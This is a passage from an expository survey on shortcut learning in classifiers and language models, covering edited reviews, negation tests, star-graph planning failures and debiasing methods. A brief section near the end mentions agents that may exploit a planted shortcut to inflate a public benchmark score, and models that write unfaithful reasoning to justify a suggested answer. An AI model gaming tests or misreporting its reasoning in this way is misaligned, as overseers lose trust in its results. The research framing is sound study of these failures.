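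The edited reviews are also distinctive enough that BERT could tell them from originals 77.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. An SVM trained and tested on edited reviews scored 91.2%, compared with 80.0% for one trained and tested on originals. The editors probably used a fairly small set of opinion words, since "great", "good" and "best" were among the words they added most often when making a review positive. A classifier trained on both versions could in principle have learned to recognise edited reviews and apply a different rule to them.

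Results on unedited text partly answer this concern. Classifiers trained on both original and edited reviews almost always did better on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets than classifiers trained on the same number of original reviews. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 80.0% to 85.1%, and the Bi-LSTM's from 65.9% to 82.7%. A follow-up paper, *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), used test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, and some of these gains shrank. BERT then gained 3.3 points on Amazon reviews, and a slightly different Bi-LSTM gained only 2.5.

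In the follow-up, the experimenters also tested whether the edited words were the ones that mattered by replacing words in the original training reviews with random ones. Replacing every word the editors had changed lowered an SVM's accuracy on Yelp reviews by 28.7 points, while replacing all the other words raised it by 1.5 points. On IMDb reviews, each replacement lowered accuracy by 10 or 11 points. The unedited words therefore helped the SVM on reviews like those in its training data, but not on Yelp. Replacing the edited words lowered BERT's accuracy on Yelp by 31.4 points, and replacing the others lowered it by 13.6.

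BERT's accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 82.2% on edited reviews, which is evidence against any general claim that neural networks judge sentiment by incidental words. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT benefited from pretraining on a larger body of text, where the accidental associations between words and sentiment may not have held.

The follow-up offers another possible reason. Suppose an author's opinion determines the label, and genre words are merely correlated with the opinion because both have a common cause. A linear model that measures the opinion exactly gives the genre words no weight. But if its measurement contains random error with variance $n$, and all the other variances and effects in the example are set to 1, the best weights for opinion and genre are

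$$\beta_{\text{opinion}} = \frac{3}{3+2n}, \qquad \beta_{\text{genre}} = \frac{n}{3+2n}$$

The weights are 0.6 and 0.2 at $n = 1$ and equal at $n = 3$. Using genre helps a classifier that extracts opinions poorly, even if it has no preference for simple cues. BERT may rely less on incidental words because it extracts opinions better. Kaushik and colleagues call this analysis speculative, since reviews don't literally contain measurement error.

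### Negation

To find out whether a classifier uses the way words combine, experimenters need sentences whose opinion words point to the wrong label. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built a tool called CheckList that generates such sentences from templates. In late 2019, they tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, after fine-tuning both on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. The table gives the share of sentences each got wrong:

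| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
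| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8% | 90.8% | 81.6% | 55.4% | 54.8% |

Nearly all the systems could handle a plain opinion word. When the negation came at the end or far from the opinion word, most of them failed far more often than they would have by guessing. We would expect this if "awful" or "great" determined the answer and the negation had little effect.

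RoBERTa did much better than BERT when the negation came at the end, although the two have similar designs and similar accuracies on SST-2 (94.8% and 92.7%). The problem barely showed up in ordinary testing. About 18% of the SST-2 validation sentences contain a negation, and BERT got 91.5% of those right. In most of them, the other words probably pointed to the right label or the negation was easy to handle.

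The failure rates apply to particular sentence patterns, so they don't measure how often the systems made mistakes in everyday use. The templates are also about airlines, while BERT and RoBERTa learned sentiment from film reviews.

Negation remained a problem in some later classifiers. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) reports consistent failures on negation in two sentiment classifiers. One was SiEBERT, a large version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on 15 sentiment tasks. On one of the paper's templates, the two got 46.9% and 70.5% right. They also had particular trouble with texts in which a negative opinion changes to a positive one.

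### Shuffling the words

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the words in SST-2 sentences that classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and a third similar model had labelled correctly. The classifiers still got 84% of the shuffled sentences right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their average confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.96.

The same pretrained models do use word order if the task requires it. When Pham and colleagues fine-tuned them to judge whether sentences were grammatical, shuffling the words reduced their accuracy to 51%.

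Keeping the same label for a shuffled sentence isn't necessarily a mistake. A person who had to label "performances thrilling the are" would probably choose "positive" too. The test shows that most SST-2 sentences can be classified without word order, but not that the classifiers ignored the order when it was available.

Pham and colleagues also looked for the single word that most influenced RoBERTa's answer in each sentence it had labelled correctly under all five shuffles they tried. If a sentiment dictionary listed that word as positive, the sentence was always positive, and if it listed the word as negative, the sentence was negative 94.4% of the time. They estimate that one such word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of SST-2 sentences. Their direct evidence covers only a little over a third of the dataset, because the sentences in this test made up about 65% of it and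 the dictionary contained only about 57% of their most influential words.

Then they tried to make RoBERTa more sensitive to word order by first training it to detect sentences with two words swapped. After fine-tuning for sentiment, it classified fewer shuffled sentences correctly (77% instead of 84%), so it was using the order more. But its average accuracy on ordinary SST-2 sentences didn't improve (94.2%, against 94.5% before). Training on SST-2 does little to make a network learn more about word order, because the words alone are nearly enough to predict the sentiment.

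*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) supports this with a stricter test. The experimenters gave a system only the unordered words of each sentence. GPT-2, a small language model, helped arrange them in a plausible order, and BERT classified the result. The system kept at least 94% of the usual accuracy on SST-2. It is a bag-of-words model, though an elaborate one, because it never receives the original word order. The paper adds that the classifiers themselves need words in some sensible order to perform well, so it would be wrong to conclude that BERT merely adds up word scores.

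### Making the edits automatically

Paying people to edit reviews is expensive, so several researchers have automated the editing. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) replaced opinion words with their antonyms and reversed the label. To find the opinion words, they searched for nearly identical sentences with opposite labels, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". In film reviews, this method found 32 words, and human annotators agreed with 27 of those choices.

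Adding automatically edited reviews to the original IMDb training data raised a linear bag-of-words classifier's accuracy on reviews edited by people from 61.5% to 74.4%, but lowered its accuracy on original reviews from 81.6% to 74.2%. With a list of 282 opinion words chosen by people, the figures were 85.7% and 77.3%. Training on reviews edited by people still gave the best results, 86.9% on edited reviews and 81.8% on originals.

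On reviews of Kindle books, the original classifier scored "free" at −1.41 because the word was common in negative reviews. Training with antonyms raised the score to −0.92. On film reviews, it lowered the score of "terrible" from −1.28 to −2.34. The method improves the word scores, but the classifier still just adds them up, so it can't correctly label the four phrases at the start of this section.

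Methods that rewrite whole sentences can produce more varied examples. *CORE* (2022) finds existing text and edits it to reverse the label. The added data helped even when compared with human edits, and the paper attributes this to greater variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) allows looser rewrites than a minimal edit. Adding these rewrites mostly improved results on reviews from other sources, but accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews was generally similar or slightly worse.

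Automatic rewriting doesn't always help, though. In their follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues tried four style-transfer systems, which rewrite text to change its sentiment. An SVM trained on original reviews and the best of these rewrites scored 74.3% on Amazon reviews, about the same as one trained with more unedited reviews instead (74.5%). An SVM trained with human edits scored 79.3%.

### Why edited data can also hide useful cues

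The mechanism that removes the weight from "horror" can remove it from useful words as well. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, show this with an original text and its edited version. Let $x_r$ be the part that the editor changes, $c_r$ its replacement, and $x_c$ the part that stays the same. If the original is positive and the edited version negative, a step of gradient descent on a linear model changes the weights in proportion to

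$$\Delta w_r \propto p(m_x)\,x_r - p(m_c)\,c_r, \qquad \Delta w_c \propto \big[p(m_x) - p(m_c)\big]\,x_c$$

where $p$ is the pull of an example, as in the account of gradient starvation, and $m_x$ and $m_c$ are the margins of the two versions. In this example, $x_r$ and $c_r$ have opposite signs, so both versions push $w_r$ in the same direction. Their effects on $w_c$ cancel when the model is equally confident about both.

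An edited pair doesn't train a linear model to give weight to words that appear in both versions. The experimenters want this for "horror", but it also happens to "not" when an editor changes "not good" to "not bad". A network that can represent combinations of words could still learn from such a pair, though training with cross-entropy would let it concentrate on the edited words if those were enough.

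Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested this on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In a sentence about two children eating, an editor might change "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors change only verbs, a model may learn to ignore numbers. Joshi and He proved that a linear model can be less robust when trained on edits that cover too small a share of the useful cues than when trained without edited data.

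Their results with RoBERTa were consistent with this. A model trained on pairs in which editors had only inserted words scored 55.0% on pairs in which they had changed a negation, while a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 69.3%. Covering more kinds of edit improved accuracy on a different dataset, even with the total held at 1,400 examples. But with more than about 2,000 training examples, ordinary data did better than edited data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also found that edited data had no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data for this task, and that it could make models less robust to difficult examples.

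For sentiment, the picture is better but the gains depend on the model. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models on IMDb reviews and tested them on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews, tweets and SST-2, keeping the amount of training data equal:

| Training method | BERT, IMDb | BERT, other sources | RoBERTa, IMDb | RoBERTa, other sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reviews | 90.2% | 85.4% | 92.7% | 87.1% |
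| Ordinary reviews and paraphrases, with contrastive loss | 90.4% | 85.8% | 93.1% | 89.3% |
| Original and edited reviews | 88.2% | 86.3% | 90.1% | 87.7% |
| Original and edited reviews, with contrastive loss (PairCFR) | 89.6% | 87.7% | 91.7% | 89.9% |

A contrastive loss trains a network to represent texts with the same label similarly and texts with different labels differently. It compares each review with many others as well as with its edited version, so unedited words can still matter. Training RoBERTa on edited reviews without this loss improved its accuracy on text from other sources by only half a point. Training it with the loss on machine-made paraphrases worked better, even though the paraphrases kept the original labels.

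### CoBA and more recent classifiers

*CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to generate more varied counterexamples. The language model first breaks a review into short statements, each with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "their burger / feels / incredibly fresh". Several trained classifiers then vote on which words matter. The method treats a word as essential to the label if it is important to most of the classifiers, and as a possible spurious cue if it is important to only a few.

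The language model rewrites the statements that contain essential words so that they support the opposite label, and leaves those with suspect words unchanged. It then reorders some statements, drops others, and turns the remaining ones back into a text. The new text might still mention horror films, for instance, but express the opposite opinion of them.

Adding this data raised BERT's accuracy on IMDb from 91.5% to 95.4%, compared with 93.2% when the added reviews were edited by people. The accuracy of ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, rose from 94.1% to 96.9%, slightly below the 97.2% it reached with human edits. All these accuracies are on ordinary test reviews, so the gains could come from better use of single words as well as from better handling of sentences.

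Jin and colleagues also report a much larger gain on the edited IMDb reviews, where BERT went from 52.3% to 87.2%. This 35-point gain is hard to take at face value because the baseline is far below earlier results. Kaushik and colleagues had measured 82.2% for BERT after training on only 1,700 original reviews and 88.3% after training on 19,000, without any edited data. If those figures are the right comparison, the augmented model did no better than ordinary BERT.

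The vote can identify a spurious word only if most of the classifiers don't rely on it. If most of them have learned that "horror" is negative, the vote will label the word essential. Separately trained networks can share a cue in this way, as they all did in the slab experiments. However, the method lets developers add suspect words by hand.

The paper's measurements suggest that classifiers often differ in which words matter. In IMDb reviews, all four related networks had a word in common among their five most important ones in only 7% to 9% of cases, depending on how the researchers measured importance. At least two of the four had one in common in 75% to 81% of cases. A vote among networks may therefore catch cues peculiar to one network, but would be less likely to catch shortcuts that several share.

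The models in these experiments are small by 2026 standards, and most are fine-tuned versions of BERT or its relatives. Their failure rates may not apply to current large language models, which have had far more pretraining, since even BERT and RoBERTa differ greatly on negation at the end of a sentence.

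## Do large pretrained models still rely on simple cues?

Large pretrained models rely less on some simple cues than earlier networks did, but researchers still find shortcuts in them. Most experiments that identify a cue use models at least a generation old, or small models trained for the purpose. The strongest models of late 2026 still fail some elementary tasks, but the tests that reveal these failures don't identify the cause.

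Pretraining seems to help. BERT lost much less accuracy than a bag-of-words classifier on film reviews edited to reverse their sentiment. Based on the compression argument of Marty and colleagues, this may be because a model that has already learned a complex cue needs little extra data to use it. But pretraining data contains simple cues too, and the usual way of training language models can create new ones.

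### How the correct answer can hide the hard step

Most language models learn by next-token prediction, which means predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. During training, those earlier tokens come from the correct text, even where the model would have written something else. Researchers call this teacher forcing. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning a very simple task.

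The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which separate arms extend from a central node. Suppose the centre is node 7, one arm runs 7→3→12→5, and the other runs 7→9→1→8. The model receives the edges in random order (1→8, 7→3, 12→5, 9→1, 3→12, 7→9), followed by the start, 7, and the goal, 5. The correct answer is 7, 3, 12, 5.

Given the correct 3, the model can predict 12 by finding the edge that begins with 3, and then predict 5 from 12 in the same way. This local rule fails only at the first step, because two edges begin with 7. To choose between them, the model has to determine where each arm ends. Working backwards from 5 would be easy, since only one edge leads into each of 5, 12 and 3.

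If $G$ stands for the edges and the goal, the training loss for this example is

$$-\log p(3 \mid G, 7)\; -\; \log p(12 \mid G, 7, 3)\; -\; \log p(5 \mid G, 7, 3, 12)$$

The second and third terms could have taught the model to trace the arm back from the goal, but the local rule brings them close to zero, so they contribute almost nothing. A model that picks an arm at random still has a loss of $\log 2$ from the first term. To reduce that loss on new graphs, the model must get the whole backward search right, because one wrong step makes the search no better than a guess.

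Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this can make learning intractable. If each of $l$ steps could use any of $|C|$ operations, the learner may have to try $|C|^l$ combinations, or 100,000 for five steps and ten operations. The argument relies on strong assumptions. A learner biased towards repeating one operation at every step, for example, would have only ten combinations to try.

They trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. These are the results for GPT-2 large, which had already trained on ordinary text:

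| Arms | Nodes per arm, including the centre | Guessing | Standard training | Path written backwards | Earlier steps hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

With standard training, the model did no better than picking an arm at random. A small transformer trained from scratch and Mamba, a recurrent network, did about as badly. Most of the shortcuts described in earlier sections cause errors only when conditions change, but these models failed on data just like their training data.

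The experimenters checked that the models had learned the local rule by giving them a random first node and letting them continue. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that node's arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

The last two columns of the table show the results when the experimenters removed one part of the problem. Writing the path backwards makes every step easy, including the first. Hiding the earlier steps means replacing them with dummy tokens during training, so the model can't use the local rule. With those steps hidden, GPT-2 large learned several of the graphs almost perfectly, but the models trained from scratch nearly always failed.

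This resembles gradient starvation, except that the first step still provides a strong training signal for as long as the model gets it wrong. The models eventually eliminated that error on the training graphs by memorising each graph's first step, much as the slab networks memorised their exceptions.

The first step is hard to learn even without the local rule. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 large to predict only that step, it still did no better than guessing. The rule therefore seems to hurt learning indirectly, by making the other steps useless as guidance for the first.

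### Does predicting further ahead help?

Later work found several ways to solve the task. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) agrees that a shortcut absorbs the training signal, but shows that decoder-only models, the standard design for language models, can learn the task if the supervision is changed. Frydenlund attributes the difficulty to the task being too minimal to break into easier parts.

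One change is to train the model to predict several future tokens at once. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on graphs with two arms of five nodes. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used. When the model predicted one extra token, accuracy reached 100% with 500,000 training examples.

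Their explanation is easiest to follow on a graph whose arms contain only the centre, a middle node and an end. At the first step, a model that predicts two tokens must predict both the middle node and the goal. The goal is easy to predict because it is already in the prompt, and learning to predict it trains the first layer to attend to it. The second layer can then search for the node that leads to the goal. Next-token training doesn't give the first layer this separate signal. Huang and colleagues proved this for a simplified two-layer transformer and found a similar attention pattern in a standard eight-layer one.

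They also tested whether the shortcut was the only problem, using binary trees, where the path branches at every step and the local rule never works. With more data, next-token training began to succeed on trees, as we would expect if the shortcut had held it back on stars. But multi-token training was still better in most settings, so it must also help in some other way.

The benefit varied greatly on less artificial problems. On 3-SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

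Multi-token prediction doesn't solve every star graph either. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that it failed on graphs with five arms of length five, even when predicting four tokens at once. Training the model to predict the order of upcoming tokens gave perfect accuracy. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a model to predict its own next internal state, and reports success on every graph it tested, including some on which multi-token prediction failed.

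### Can larger models find the path?

Larger models find somewhat longer paths, but the improvement is small relative to the increase in size. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests models only on the first node of the correct arm. With no later steps to predict, the test measures how hard the first step is to learn without the shortcut.

A transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, learned graphs with three nodes after the centre, as in the example above. It failed at four, and making it larger didn't help. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4 wasn't available for fine-tuning, so the experimenters gave it a few solved examples in the prompt and turned off its written reasoning, and it reached seven. These limits are generous, because a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of arms.

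The small transformer's success is compatible with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, although Xu and colleagues present the two results as contradictory. The shortest arms in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments had four nodes after the centre, and the small transformer also failed at that length.

The limit seems to be mostly in what models can discover during training. Large models trained on arms of six, seven or eight nodes never did better than guessing, yet some trained on arms of five could handle arms of eight in testing. Xu and colleagues also cite a study by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers learned searches of at least 15 steps from a mixture of easy and hard graphs. Models can learn the first steps of the search from short arms, which fits the explanation that training on long arms provides too little guidance.

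Writing out the steps removes the difficulty almost entirely. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write the backward path before answering, the models solved graphs of 20 steps after 20 training updates. We can therefore infer little from the failure about current models that write out their reasoning.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels may fail to learn how to plan a plot twist, because the earlier events make the resolution easy to predict. They haven't tested this, and they say they don't know whether this kind of failure extends to everyday text generation.

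### Sentence patterns that stand in for meaning

Pretrained language models can also learn to associate a sentence's grammar with its topic. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" It gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same sequence of parts of speech.

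To study this under control, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a work's genre, had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on the same kinds of fact with either the usual pattern or one from another subject area. Each cell gives accuracy with the usual pattern, then with the other one:

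| Model size | Training wording | Paraphrase | Random words in the same pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | 93% / 42% | 53% / 44% | 24% / 25% |
| 7 billion | 92% / 51% | 75% / 63% | 22% / 27% |
| 13 billion | 94% / 40% | 84% / 50% | 13% / 24% |

Changing the pattern lowered the models' accuracy by 41 to 54 points, and the largest model lost the most. Replacing key words with antonyms while keeping the usual pattern had little effect, with accuracy between 90% and 93%. But the pattern alone wasn't enough, because accuracy fell sharply when the words in it were random.

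It is hard to call this a failure to use a better cue, because of how the experiment was designed. Shaib and colleagues wrote neutral sentences, roughly of the form "X has an established relationship with Y", so that no word would reveal the subject area. Apart from X itself, only the sentence pattern indicated which fact was needed. A person who had learned from these examples might also have relied on the pattern. The experiment shows that models with up to 13 billion parameters readily learn such a cue, but it does not show that they would prefer it to clear wording.

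A second test used models as their developers had released them, with instructions from FlanV2, a collection of tasks written in fixed templates. Shaib and colleagues treated templates that led a model to the right answer as familiar, and those that led to a wrong answer as coming from another area. They then replaced words in both groups with synonyms. On a task of judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters scored 85% on the familiar group and 48% on the other. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and GPT-4o-mini 100% and 44%. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both.

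These gaps are weak evidence of a link between grammar and subject. A template that led to a wrong answer will often do so again when its words are replaced with synonyms, whatever the reason for the error, so sorting the templates by success creates some of the gap. Several figures for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4-Maverick are exact sixths, eighths or ninths, which suggests that they are based on very few cases. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm whether GPT-4o or Llama-4 was trained on FlanV2, and that they tested no reasoning models.

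### Shortcuts planted in prompts and data

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by planting a shortcut themselves. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) did this with models trained on arithmetic modulo 38, where only the remainder after division by 38 counts. In some prompts, one of the numbers was 0, 2 or 19, which correlate directly with the answer. Throughout training, the models skipped reasoning steps more often on these prompts than on others.

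The paper compares this to a prompt that mentions a famous professor favours option C. Earlier work found that language models tend to adopt such a suggestion and then write reasoning to support it. Written reasoning may therefore help a model with a star graph, where no easy answer is available, but fail to stop it from taking a shortcut when one exists. The arithmetic experiments used synthetic data, so they can't show how often this happens in current models.

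Shortcuts remain a problem for language models in practice, according to *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026). A second model edits each input to change the value of a known shortcut, and the system averages the original model's predictions over the versions. This method did better than others that leave the model unchanged, and came close to fine-tuning on data in which the shortcut was balanced. Averaging could only have helped if the original predictions depended on the shortcut.

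Matton and colleagues also proved that the best weights for the average depend on the training distribution. In general, the trained model and unlabelled test data are not enough to determine them. This is a practical problem for users of large models, who rarely know what was in the training data.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) tests AI agents by planting shortcuts in tables of data that they have to model. The shortcut works on the public test set but not on a hidden one, so a gap between the two scores shows that an apparent improvement wasn't real. In two of the tasks, the data also contains a genuine signal that the agent could use instead. In a third, there is no genuine signal, and a good agent should report that.

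Such a gap may have a different cause from the myopia discussed so far. A classifier trained by gradient descent doesn't choose which cues to learn, but an agent might choose a shortcut because the task rewards a high public score, even if it could also find the genuine signal.

Test questions can contain unintended shortcuts. If a language model can pick the right option without seeing the question, the options must contain useful information, but that information isn't always a shortcut. For instance, if only one of four options is a true statement, a model may pick it using facts it learned in training.

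In *BenchMarker* (2026), language models scored much higher on questions they could answer from the options alone than on other questions. But when the paper's toolkit also factored in how the models had reached those options-only answers, the questions it flagged as containing shortcuts had slightly lower accuracy than the rest. Counting every correct options-only answer as a shortcut would therefore misrepresent what the models' scores depend on.

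### Shape and texture in chat models that take images

Chat models that take images follow shape more often than the ImageNet classifiers described earlier, but less often than people. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a wide range of these models, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, on cue-conflict images. The models either chose among 16 labels or wrote a short description.

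When the vision-language models chose a label, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, compared with 96% for people and 22% for a standard ResNet-50. Most had a similar shape bias when they described the image instead, though one scored only 38.2%. GPT-4V was unusual in refusing to answer about a tenth of the time.

Most of the difference from the ResNet-50 probably comes from the image encoder, the part of the model that processes the image. Many of these systems use CLIP's encoder, which has a shape bias of about 60% by itself. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 chat models with their own encoders. Shape bias changed significantly in only four, rising in two and falling in two. The change was never more than 9.5 points.

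The language model still affects individual answers. A chat model and its encoder often made mistakes on different images, and the encoder's output contained information about both cues. But the three chat models whose confidence the researchers could examine usually assigned nearly all of it to one option. In one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the second most likely option was usually not the one that matched the conflicting cue. The language model had apparently kept either shape or texture and discarded the other, much as the last layers of an ordinary classifier do.

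Users can ask these models to attend to one cue. Gavrikov and colleagues tried this with prompts written by hand and prompts optimised by another language model. The prompts moved InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little effect on how often the model named either cue. Shifting the bias towards texture was generally easier than shifting it towards shape, because neutral prompts already gave results close to those of prompts that asked for shape. A version with a larger language model was no easier to steer.

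The search for optimised prompts used the test images, so the full range might not hold for new images. Even with these prompts, neither cue became completely dominant. People told to ignore shape likewise still had a shape bias of about 70%.

Prompts had a smaller effect on a different pair of cues. The researchers blended the coarse patterns of one photograph with the fine detail of another and recorded which photograph the model's answer matched. Among answers that matched either photograph, InternVL-Chat 1.1 followed the coarse patterns 34.5% of the time with a neutral prompt, and LLaVA-NeXT 7B did so 52.4% of the time. Optimised prompts changed these figures by at most about four percentage points.

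The texture results have the same weaknesses as the cue-conflict test, including unclear textures and the use of a ratio. They show that a model can combine vision with language and still inherit its encoder's biases. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so current systems may have different biases.

### Simple questions that the strongest models get wrong

Tests of current models mainly measure whether they fail, and seldom vary one cue at a time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

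On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers also measured how often a model answered every variant correctly on every try. On this measure, the five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. At least one try succeeded in every family, so the models could do these tasks, but not reliably.

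These mistakes don't show that the model relied on simple cues, because the test doesn't identify the cue behind any answer. Random errors alone would produce a drop of this kind. Four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only 89% of the time. To show that a shortcut was responsible, an experimenter would have to change a suspected cue, such as the usual number of mugs in a picture, and check whether the errors changed with it.

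Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols. The models may overlook details and rely on what such pictures usually show. But their image encoders could equally be losing the details, in which case the models couldn't have used them.

The scores also don't estimate how often these models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. This filter makes the test good at finding weaknesses but excludes the many easy questions that all the models answered correctly.

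The best models now do better even on text questions designed to mislead. SimpleBench contains over 200 questions on everyday reasoning, including trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and the benchmark's website once stated that they outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but that statement is now crossed out. A high score on such questions is evidence that a model doesn't generally answer from surface wording, though it may still rely on cues that the questions don't test.

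## Can training be changed so that a model uses the complex cue?

Several changes to training can make a model use a complex cue, but they all need some information about which cue is wanted. A developer may know what kind of simple cue to avoid, or have some examples where the simple cue gives the wrong answer. A developer with neither can train several different models and choose among them later. Earlier sections describe other methods, such as stylised images, edited reviews and spectral decoupling.

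### Training against a myopic partner

Nobody can list every texture in a collection of photographs, but it is easy to build a network that sees only small patches and so has to rely on local cues. ReBias, the method that Bahng and colleagues introduced together with Biased MNIST, trains such a network as a partner and penalises the main network for resembling it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Build a partner network $g$ that can use the simple cue but not the complex one. For the coloured digits, the main network $f$ has filters 7 pixels wide, while the partner's filters cover one pixel at a time, so it can detect colours but not shapes.
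2. On a small batch of training images, adjust $f$ to lower $\mathcal{L}(f) + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}(f,g)$. Here $\mathcal{L}(f)$ is the classification loss, and HSIC measures how strongly the two networks' representations depend on each other.
3. On the same batch, adjust $g$ to lower $\mathcal{L}(g) - \lambda_g\,\text{HSIC}(f,g)$. This trains the partner to classify well and to match $f$ as closely as its design allows.
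4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training settles, then discard the partner.

The partner keeps training because a fixed partner would rule out only one way of using colour. If the main network $f$ finds another way, the partner can learn it too. The main network can avoid this only by using something that no network of the partner's design can represent.

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, compares the two networks' views of which images are alike. For each network, take every pair of images in a batch of $m$ and calculate a similarity score, which is 1 if the network represents both images identically and falls towards 0 as the representations move apart. Subtracting each row's average from this table gives $\tilde{K}^f$ for the main network and $\tilde{K}^g$ for the partner. A simple estimate of HSIC is then

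$$\text{HSIC}(f,g) \approx \frac{1}{(m-1)^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde{K}^f_{ij}\,\tilde{K}^g_{ij}$$

ReBias uses a corrected version of this estimate. The sum is large when both networks represent the same pairs as unusually similar. A partner that detects only colour represents a 3 and a 7 on red backgrounds as similar, so the main network can lower the sum by representing them differently. With similarity scores of this kind, the exact HSIC is zero only if the two representations are statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

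Full independence isn't possible here, though. If colour matches the digit in 99% of the images, a network that uses shape and one that uses colour will nearly always give the same answer. The penalty therefore conflicts with accuracy, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

These are the accuracies on digits with random background colours. RUBi, an earlier method, also has a partner but uses its scores to reweight the main network's scores during training:

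| Share of exceptions | Standard training | ReBias | RUBi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10.4% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| 0.3% | 33.4% | 64.2% | 43.0% |
| 0.5% | 72.1% | 76.0% | 90.4% |
| 1% | 89.1% | 88.1% | 93.6% |
| Average | 51.2% | 62.7% | 60.2% |

ReBias has the best average because it helps most when exceptions are very rare. With 1% exceptions, it did slightly worse than standard training, though a difference of one point over three runs may be due to chance. RUBi reached 93.6% there, so improvement was still possible.

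Bahng and colleagues also tried ReBias on videos of ten kinds of action. The main network processed several frames together, while the partner processed single frames, so it could recognise a swimming pool but not a movement. They trained on ordinary videos and tested on videos of mime artists, who perform the actions without the usual scenery or objects. ReBias raised accuracy from 18.9% with standard training to 22.4%, where guessing would give about 10%. The partner alone scored 18.4%, so standard training had gained almost nothing from motion on these videos, and ReBias had gained only a little. On ImageNet photographs, with a BagNet as the partner, the paper reports gains of one to five points on several tests, but *RC2020 Report* could not replicate these results.

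### A bag-of-words partner

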